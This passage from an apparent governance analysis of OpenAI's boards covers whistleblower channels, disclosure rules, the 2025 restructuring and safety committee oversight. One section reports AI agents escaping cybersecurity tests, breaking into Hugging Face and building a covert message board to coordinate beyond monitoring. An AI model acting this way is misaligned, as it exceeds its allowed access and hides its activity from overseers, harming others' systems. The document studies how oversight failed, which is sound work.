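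Each added reporting channel takes up some of the directors' limited time. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", in which a board gets so many uncoordinated reports that it struggles to use them. Four reports also provide much less independent evidence than they seem to if the people who wrote them all relied on the same test results.

### Hotlines and California's SB 53

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline after its 2023 crisis. Listed companies have had to provide something similar for complaints about accounting since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, extends the idea to catastrophic risks. It applies to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million, and requires four things of them:

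- They must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously.
- They must update the employee every month on the investigation and on what they have done in response.
- They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.
- If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share it does not extend to that person.

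An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Many early warnings would not meet that threshold. But large developers also break SB 53 if they don't follow their own published safety framework, so an employee who sees the company skip a test the framework requires may be able to report that.

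The duty to inform directors is the most valuable part, because a hotline whose reports go no further than the chief executive adds little to an ordinary complaint. But the company still investigates itself, and if an employee accuses the chief executive, the investigators may well work for the chief executive. Contractors and most other staff have no right to use the channel. Anonymity is also weak in small teams, since a report about a test result that only six people saw has only six possible sources.

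Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such reports. Auditors are more independent of executives than other staff are. Because they work for the company, an employee can show them confidential material without leaking it. They could also ask follow-up questions, which many anonymous systems make difficult.

### The warnings before July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the company's technical report, which found that the agents had turned a software storage tool into a message board and used it to communicate and to move through the network.

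The New York Times later reported that two employees had raised concerns with top executives months earlier. According to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the employees wrote in emails that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would be ready on time.

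| When | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees thought monitoring was inadequate | They emailed top executives, who did not add safeguards |
| Late May | A team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents go online without permission | They did not grasp the wider significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
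| July | An audit revealed the wider significance | OpenAI investigated and disclosed the break-in |

OpenAI once rebuilt the storage tool and wiped the message board, but the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting. Engineers understood the traffic only after the July audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues take both findings from a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. OpenAI accepted that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

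OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed when its directors first heard about the traffic, the alert or the employees' emails, so it is impossible to say whether the board missed a warning or never got one.

The table shows two different failures. The engineers in May and the on-call staff in June had relevant facts but did not see why they mattered. Nobody was hiding anything from the board, and the on-call staff had the authority to stop the test. Adams and Ferreira's model does not cover this case, because nobody yet understood that there was anything to withhold. A hotline would not have helped much. An internal audit in the spring might have helped if the auditors had asked what agents could reach from inside the test and who would decide to stop it.

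The two employees did see a problem, but the executives did not pass their warning on to the board. This fits the model better, because telling the board could have led it to delay a release that the executives wanted. SB 53's channel suits this case, because if the employees had used it, the directors should have received their report within about three months, quite possibly before the break-in. It is unclear whether the employees tried to use it.

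Delivering reports to the board quarterly would have been too slow for the June alert, because agents broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, 22 days after it. The directors might not have seen an employee's report filed on 1 July until the end of September. Boards of AI companies need a faster route for some events. For instance, a company could require staff to tell the board's safety committee within two days whenever an agent gets out of a test environment, even if they think the escape was harmless. The committee would receive many trivial notices, but it would not depend on an engineer's guess about which ones matter.

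Marcus argued that OpenAI's directors should be liable if they do nothing about the company's management. Liability would be hard to establish under Delaware law, because shareholders generally have to show that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. A board that has a formal reporting system but rarely hears bad news is fairly safe in court, so the threat of lawsuits gives directors only a weak reason to look for problems.

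### The dismissal of three safety researchers

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both accounts of the firings.

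OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The Associated Press quoted the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three replied in a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access. Korbak added that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company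 had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and an employer often can't publish personnel files. The three researchers have their reputations to defend. But their accounts are specific enough to check. There should be a record of Wang's request to the IT staff, and probably of most of what Korbak sent to METR. An independent lawyer working for the board could review both records in a few days.

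The dismissals could damage OpenAI's reporting channels even if they were justified. The three wrote that colleagues were "afraid to speak". An employee who doesn't know which rule Korbak broke can't tell how to work safely with an evaluator, so the cautious choice is to tell METR less. OpenAI could then formally keep its promise of access while the evaluators learned less from the people they met.

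SB 53 would not clearly protect someone in Korbak's position. It bans retaliation against covered employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. That list does not include private evaluators, even those the company invited in.

A board could require one of its committees to approve the dismissal of anyone who works with outside evaluators or has recently reported a safety concern. This would have made OpenAI's decision more credible if the evidence was good, and might have prevented it if the evidence was poor. But an employee who expects to be dismissed could file a report to gain protection, so the committee would have to decide quickly and examine the alleged misconduct as well as the timing of the dismissal.

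### Staff pressure on Greg Brockman

Employees can also press executives directly. In 2025 Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The super PAC expected another $25 million in early 2026. Some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

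At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify how OpenAI was connected to the fund, according to one employee cited in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June Kwon, now the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a public statement, Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, for the news site Semafor. The company wrote in the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. However, Transformer reports that one of the fund's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

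Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff in a message that he had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt terrible that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here". A rival political fund, the Guardrails Alliance, credited his decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. It had an interest in that conclusion, since a group of OpenAI employees planned to give it more than $200,000. Brockman's words support that explanation to some extent. But the second donation was already late by the end of March, before the meeting with Lehane, so he may already have had doubts.

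No director seems to have been involved in this. Brockman was spending his own money, so the board may have had no power to stop him. It still had good reason to take an interest, because the public might reasonably see a president's political spending as a sign of what the company wants.

### When an informal channel replaces a board

An informal channel informs a board when directors learn something from it and then make the decision themselves, as they did after Sutskever privately approached Toner in 2023. It replaces the board when the people using it settle the matter on their own or leave the directors only one realistic choice. The staff's letter threatening to leave largely replaced the board, and the campaign over Brockman's donation bypassed it entirely.

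Staff pressure can be a reasonable substitute where most employees know the facts and the board has little authority, as with the donation. It is much less suitable for safety decisions. Only a few people at OpenAI knew about the alert on 27 June, so their colleagues could not protest. Employees who own shares may also prefer a quick release, just as the planned share sale gave many of them a reason to want Altman back in 2023.

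Executives who expect conflict with their staff also have a reason to tell them less, just as they do with a strict board. If Brockman's critics had needed internal documents to make their case, the company might have restricted access to those documents. That would have hurt the board too, because fewer employees would have known enough to warn the directors of problems.

Boards could learn from some of this pressure. For example, they could require that any letter signed by, say, 5% of employees go to the independent directors, who would have to reply within a month. Executives criticised in the letter could respond before the directors replied. Employees could still threaten to quit if they disliked the reply, but by then the directors would have heard both sides.

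## What outsiders can learn about a board

Employees can press a board only about what they know, and investors, regulators and the public usually know even less. How much a company must tell outsiders depends mainly on its legal form. Of the five main American companies, only OpenAI has no listed shares, so it has the most freedom to keep information about its board private.

| | Private company | Nonprofit | Listed company |
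|---|---|---|---|
| Names of directors | Often, when it raises money | Once a year | Yes |
| Which directors are independent | No | Only how many | Yes, by name |
| Deals with directors and executives | No | Some, once a year | Most above $120,000, once a year |
| Departure of the chief executive | No | No prompt notice | Within four business days |
| A director's resignation over a disagreement | No | No | Yes, with the circumstances |

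American nonprofits file an annual tax return, Form 990, and must show it to anyone who asks. It lists the directors and their pay, and records whether the organisation has a written conflict-of-interest policy. A separate schedule covers some deals with directors, their relatives and businesses they control, for example when payments exceed $100,000 in a year. The schedule is mainly about the nonprofit's own dealings, so contracts signed by OpenAI's commercial company would probably not appear.

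The return also comes months after the events it covers. With the usual extension, OpenAI's return for 2023 was due on 15 November 2024, almost a year after the board dismissed Altman. The form does not require an explanation of why a director left.

### Independence and related-party deals

Every year, a listed company must name the directors it considers independent. If the board knew of a tie and judged it harmless, the company must describe the type of tie, unless it already reports the tie as a related-party transaction. Investors can see roughly what the board considered, though they learn little from a description such as "ordinary commercial relationship".

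The federal rule on related-party transactions covers deals worth more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. According to eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, these people include directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their close relatives. The company must publish the person's name and the approximate value of the deal and of the person's interest in it. It must also describe how it reviews such deals and identify any that did not go through that review.

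However, under the rule, a person has no reportable interest if their only tie to the other company is a seat on its board, or shares in it, as long as all the related persons together own less than 10%. If OpenAI were listed, it would therefore not have to disclose several of the conflicts that came up in *Musk v. Altman*.

| Tie to a company that deals with OpenAI | Would OpenAI have to disclose it? |
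|---|---|
| Altman owns about a third of Helion | Yes, because the stake is above 10% |
| Taylor is chief executive of Sierra | Probably, because he is more than a director there |
| Altman owned about 9% of Reddit in 2024 | Probably not |
| Altman and Brockman own about 0.1% of Cerebras between them | Probably not |
| Altman is a director of Merge Labs and owns no shares in it | Probably not |

It seems reasonable to leave out the Cerebras shares, which are a small part of either man's wealth, but not the Reddit stake, which was worth more than $600 million. The exclusion is based on how much of the other company a person owns, but bias depends on how much the stake is worth to that person.

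A company that is about to list must disclose deals from its last three financial years, a longer period than usual. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its filing would probably have to cover deals since the start of 2024, including that year's agreement with Helion.

Companies sometimes break the rule. Mondaq's *SEC enforcement reminds companies to disclose related person transactions with family members* describes a January 2025 settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, and a payments company that had failed to disclose $4.7 million it paid over three years to siblings and children of its executives and directors. The company paid a fine.

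### Departures and disagreements

Listed companies report sudden events on Form 8-K. According to FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*, a company must file one when any director leaves for any reason, or when its chief executive, president or head of finance, accounting or operations leaves. It must also report the exit of some of its highest-paid executives. But the head of safety at an AI company could leave without any filing, unless that person was also in one of these groups.

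A listed US company has four business days to report its chief executive's departure, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023). It has to give the date but not the reason. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*, which covers 2016 to 2018, notes that the amount of detail on executives' exits "varies greatly". Nvidia, for example, gave no reason when it announced Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026.

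The rule is stricter when a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. Cooley's *SEC settles charges against HP for misleading disclosures* explains that the company must then publicly describe the circumstances. If the director writes a letter about the disagreement, the company must publish the letter too.

Hewlett-Packard broke this rule in 2006 by not disclosing that Tom Perkins had resigned in protest at its leak investigation. The SEC (2007) brought charges a year later. Parloff (2007) reports in *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* that Hewlett-Packard paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The company only had to agree not to break the rule again.

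The case did settle what counts as a disagreement. PwC's *Section 217 Item 5.02* reproduces the SEC staff's view that a dispute over the board's own process counts as one, even if nobody disagrees about the business. This gives a lone dissenter some power, because a director who threatens to resign is also threatening to make the reasons public. But a director who wants to avoid a public fight can cite other commitments, and outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether that was the real reason.

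### November 2023 under the rules for listed companies

If OpenAI had been a listed company when its board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, its Form 8-K reporting the dismissal would have been due on 24 November, two days after he returned. WilmerHale's *Form 8-K Guide* (2014) explains that the four business days allowed for filing are counted from the first business day after the event, and the following Thursday was Thanksgiving, which is not a business day.

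| Event or fact | Would a listed company have had to publish it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal and Murati's appointment | Yes, without the reasons | 24 November |
| Shear's appointment on 19 November | Yes | 24 November |
| Altman's return and three directors' departures, agreed on 21 November | Yes | 28 November |
| Why those directors left | Yes, if they resigned over a disagreement | 28 November |
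| Sutskever's memo and Murati's complaints | No | – |
| The discussions about removing Toner | No | – |
| The brief merger talks with Anthropic | Probably not, since they led to no agreement | – |

In practice, a listed company would have announced the dismissal sooner, because stock exchanges expect prompt notice of news that could move the share price. The comparison is imperfect because the directors of a listed Delaware company could not have removed Altman and Brockman from the board.

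The rules would have been more helpful earlier in the year, when the company would have had to report the departures of Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd within days. Anyone paying attention could then have seen the board shrink to six. Instead, Loeber had to piece this together from tax returns and archived web pages.

The Form 8-K rules would not have helped the employees much, since they already knew who had left and wanted to know what Altman had done. OpenAI's directors said more than Form 8-K requires when they accused him of a lack of candour. A listed company might have said less, because investors can sue over misleading statements and its lawyers would have wanted safe wording. Much of what the public now knows about that week came out because witnesses had to testify in *Musk v. Altman*.

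### The summary of the WilmerHale review

OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary of WilmerHale's review, which covered more than 30,000 documents. The special committee that had hired the firm released the summary, so readers have the client's account of the findings. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it published nothing longer. It said WilmerHale had briefed the committee several times but did not mention a written report, so the firm may have delivered some of its conclusions orally.

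Companies withhold such reports for several common reasons, though it is unclear which applied to OpenAI. Publishing legal advice can make it harder to keep related documents out of court. Witnesses may have spoken on the understanding that their names would stay private, and people the report criticises can sue.

A "breakdown in trust" could mean that Altman lied to the directors or that they misjudged him. Outsiders most needed to know which explanation WilmerHale found more convincing, but the summary of its review leaves this out. Two of the committee's members had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, which gave them a particular reason to show the evidence.

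OpenAI could have listed the main allegations and stated whether the evidence supported each one, without naming witnesses. One sentence on whether GPT-4 Turbo went through its safety review could have settled a question that lawyers were still asking Sutskever about in 2025. Enron's board disclosed much more in February 2002, when it released a special committee's report of about 200 pages, but Enron was already bankrupt and had less to lose.

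### How published frameworks score on board oversight

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which sometimes describe what the board does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the results for consistency.

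Two equally weighted criteria for oversight are whether a board committee oversees all decisions involving risk and whether a body outside the board oversees decisions.

| Company | Board committee | Body outside the board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 5% |
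| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic, a coding start-up | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scored 90% because its framework lets the Safety and Security Committee demand reports and allows the board to reverse decisions. Anthropic, whose framework named no such committee, scored 25%. But its Long-Term Benefit Trust counted as an outside body under the other criterion, so the gap makes Anthropic's oversight look weaker than the two criteria together suggest.

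These scores depend heavily on wording. Naver earned its 90% for giving the final decision to its board or risk management committee, yet its framework scored only 10% overall, the second-lowest result. A zero doesn't show that a board is inactive, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately assessed only the frameworks, and publicly traded companies such as Meta describe their board committees in other documents.

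Changes in a company's documents over time may be more informative. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that oversaw it, and the next version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who is responsible.

Stelling and colleagues disclosed that their employer, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company. G42 came third overall, though it scored zero on both criteria in the table. Anthropic has since replaced the framework they assessed, so its scores may be out of date.

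Outsiders cannot tell from a published framework whether the company follows it. xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. Outsiders can read that OpenAI's committee may demand information, but not how often it does so or whether it has ever held back a model. They also cannot tell from the 90% score when OpenAI's directors heard about the warnings before July 2026. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make vaguer ones.

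### A governance map and a decision register

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that AI companies publish two further documents. A governance map would list who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, who can overrule that person, and who must hear about it. A decision register would record each important decision before the company acts on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Staff would later add what happened.

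For each entry, the public would see only a summary of who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. The evidence and the objectors' names would go to an independent supervisor. But the public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning.

The map is the easier of the two to support because a company can publish it alone, without revealing anything about its models. It would also be useful internally. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue. If they had had a clear list of who must decide in such a case, they might have brought in someone more senior.

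A map of who holds formal power at a company may not show who holds power in practice. An accurate map of OpenAI in November 2023 would have shown that four directors could dismiss the chief executive, but not that the staff and Microsoft could make them take him back. Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that people could use such a map to work out where to apply pressure.

The register could improve decisions as well as record them. It is meant for decisions about AI systems. But if OpenAI's directors had kept a similar record when they dismissed Altman, they would have had to write that nobody had challenged the evidence, and that might have prompted them to find someone to challenge it.

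The main problem is that the independent supervisor does not exist yet. Until it does, the company would keep its own register and could leave out awkward decisions by calling them routine. Naming decision-makers could also make them too cautious, much as publishing surgeons' death rates can lead them to refuse the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that reviewers should judge the process rather than the outcome, but they admit that this only reduces the problem. They cite fifty historical precedents, from football referees to the testing of coins, but no trial at an AI company. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

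### Registers of interests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes public registers of the affiliations and financial stakes of people who audit AI companies. It also recommends that lead auditors should own no direct stake in a company they audit and that other team members should disclose theirs. The proposal does not cover directors, but the argument applies at least as strongly to them, because a board can act on problems that an auditor can only report.

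Britain's House of Commons has had a register of members' financial interests since 1974. A similar register for AI companies could list each director's and senior executive's stakes in suppliers, customers and rivals, in broad bands of value, with updates within a month of any change. It would cover private companies such as OpenAI and include stakes below the 10% threshold, such as Altman's in Reddit.

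A register would give directors less privacy, and it could deter good candidates with complicated finances. It also works better for financial interests than for personal ties such as Zilis's, which a director can disclose to the rest of the board in confidence.

### The case for confidentiality

Directors may speak less freely if their disagreements become public. A director who doubts the chief executive may keep quiet to avoid press coverage, and one who has taken a public position may find it harder to back down. Executives may also tell the board less if they expect the information to spread. Fear of lawsuits similarly made some OpenAI staff less open when they discussed Helion.

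The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence of how disclosure affects discussion. In 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a delay of about five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent after the change. A later study by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that inexperienced members conformed more but also came better prepared. Corporate directors might react more strongly, since they depend more on their colleagues' goodwill than central bankers with long fixed terms do.

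This is a good argument against publishing minutes, but a weak one against publishing who holds which powers and what directors own, because those disclosures don't reveal what anyone said in a meeting. Independent auditors could check some of what stays private. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to meeting notes and decision logs, and to publish their conclusions while keeping sensitive details confidential. An auditor could confirm, for example, that a safety committee saw the test results before a release, without reporting who argued for a delay.

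Publishing vote counts without names would show whether directors ever disagree, but on a board of seven, colleagues and reporters could often guess who a lone dissenter was. A company could instead publish how many of the year's votes were split. This would protect individual directors better, but outsiders would learn nothing about any particular release.

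## OpenAI since 2025: one group of directors on two boards

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for the whole organisation. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the commercial company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, have each had a board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors make up the company's entire board.

### The October 2025 restructuring

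OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company would have run the business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

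OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 but still defended its restructuring. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

In the final deal, the Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the shares at $140.2 billion and the rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. Whether that was a good trade depends largely on the warrant, whose full terms OpenAI has not published.

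The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Its 26% stake would not normally be enough for control. Both the Foundation and the shareholders can remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that removal by shareholders takes a two-thirds vote, and that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

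If the Foundation voted its 26% stake against removing a director, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal for it to pass. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Its power to block a removal weakens as OpenAI sells new shares. If its stake fell to 22%, about 85% of the remaining shares would be enough.

### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's commitments. The conditions in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are very similar. The ones that matter most for the two boards are:

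- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
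- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, as judged by the company's board.
- Directors on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each.

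The first condition replaces the usual balancing of interests in a public benefit corporation, but it may be less strict than it looks. Directors cannot rely on the argument that shareholders would lose money, but they can still use arguments about the mission that happen to favour shareholders. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who thinks OpenAI is more careful than its rivals can argue that releasing a model quickly serves this mission, because otherwise a less careful company would take the lead. A director can also defend revenue as a way to pay for safety research.

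Another weakness is that the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the Foundation's interests first.

OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes about it. The attorney general's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year. This is much closer supervision than most nonprofits get. However, the Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. It only has to tell the attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change of control.

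### Who sits on the two boards

| Director | Background | Foundation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes | Yes |
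| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Head of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Yes | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Yes | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | Yes | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Yes | Observer |

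In early July 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Vélez and Vince then joined both boards, raising the overlap to nine of the Foundation's ten directors. Dina reports that Taylor explained the appointments by saying their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses. On 9 September, Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both.

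Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. The California memorandum's wording is slightly ambiguous, because it refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". Read literally, this could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. Delaware's version only requires two directors who are not on the company's board, and OpenAI clearly meets it.

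Not For Private Gain (2026) counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six sit on the company's nine-member board. If every such tie disqualified a director, only three members would be independent, and OpenAI would be breaking its promise of an independent majority. That test seems too strict, since a large bank can use OpenAI's software without depending on it. But the company's board decides whether its own members are independent, and it has not published its reasoning.

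### Christiano's government post

Christiano kept his US government job when he joined the Foundation's board, although news reports suggested otherwise. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he "served" as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, and that he was joining both boards. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior adviser at the center and a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's account is more reliable because it made the appointment.

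According to a footnote in the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, in his government role, from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations is sensible, because otherwise he could test a rival's model for the government while overseeing OpenAI. But his government work has included evaluating frontier models, so the government loses some of his expertise.

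### How OpenAI decides on a risky release

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and its test results fall just below the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. The decision would go through three stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards.
2. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The final decision at this stage belongs to Altman or someone designated in his place, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, explains.
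3. The Safety and Security Committee can ask for more information, require more safeguards or halt the release. It can do this even though the model is below the threshold.

Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having "final authority" over new models. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right", which a contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to define. OpenAI has not published this contract or the 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. In the second case, a busy committee could let a model through without reviewing it.

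The committee has become more independent over time. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 with Taylor as chair and Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the company made Kolter chair and turned it into an independent oversight committee (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its other members then were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who all sit on the company's board today. If those three still serve with the two separate directors, Kolter and Christiano, and the committee decides by majority, the two need one of the three to vote with them to halt a release.

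The committee has less power over OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. Under the framework, the legal department manages changes to it, and important changes go to the committee "for oversight", which may not include a right to reject them. A third board, that of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, oversees the risks for European purposes.

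### The committee's staff and information

The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive six months later.

Taylor testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He has a point, because safety researchers need to work closely with the models, and a second research team at the Foundation might achieve little. But checking safety work takes far fewer people than doing it, and even a small team could read test reports, follow up on incidents and prepare questions for the committee.

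The Foundation could probably have such a team if it wanted one, because its own board makes the final decision on what resources it reasonably needs. But nine of that board's eleven members are also directors of the company that would have to pay for the team.

Kolter's right to see the same information as the company's directors is a clear improvement on 2023, but it doesn't help when executives tell neither board about a problem. The committee also depends on the Safety Advisory Group for evidence. Caputo (2024) pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI's leadership chose that group's members, so the chief executive controlled the people whose reports the board needed in order to oversee him.

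### Two delays and a break-in

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is encouraging, because a committee that only approved what executives sent it would not have caused delays. But Kolter did not give enough detail to judge how hard the decisions were. Executives have little reason to resist a delay of a few days, and it is unclear whether they would accept a six-month delay while a rival was about to release a similar model.

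Much less is known about the committee's part in the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings or approved the conditions under which the tests resumed after agents had crashed an internal server. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report.

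The break-in also showed a limit of the power to halt releases, because the agents did their damage during testing, before there was a release to halt. The committee's authority extends to how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better monitoring of the tests, but only if it had known about them months before the usual review.

In August OpenAI slowed some of its most advanced training runs while it worked on safeguards, according to its *Pacing our model development*. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and released its Astra model in early September, just before Christiano joined the committee. It is unclear whether the committee asked for the slowdown. OpenAI had classed Astra as possibly having critical cyber capabilities before its Preparedness Framework set out safeguards for models at that level. The committee may therefore have had to judge the safeguards without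 an agreed standard.

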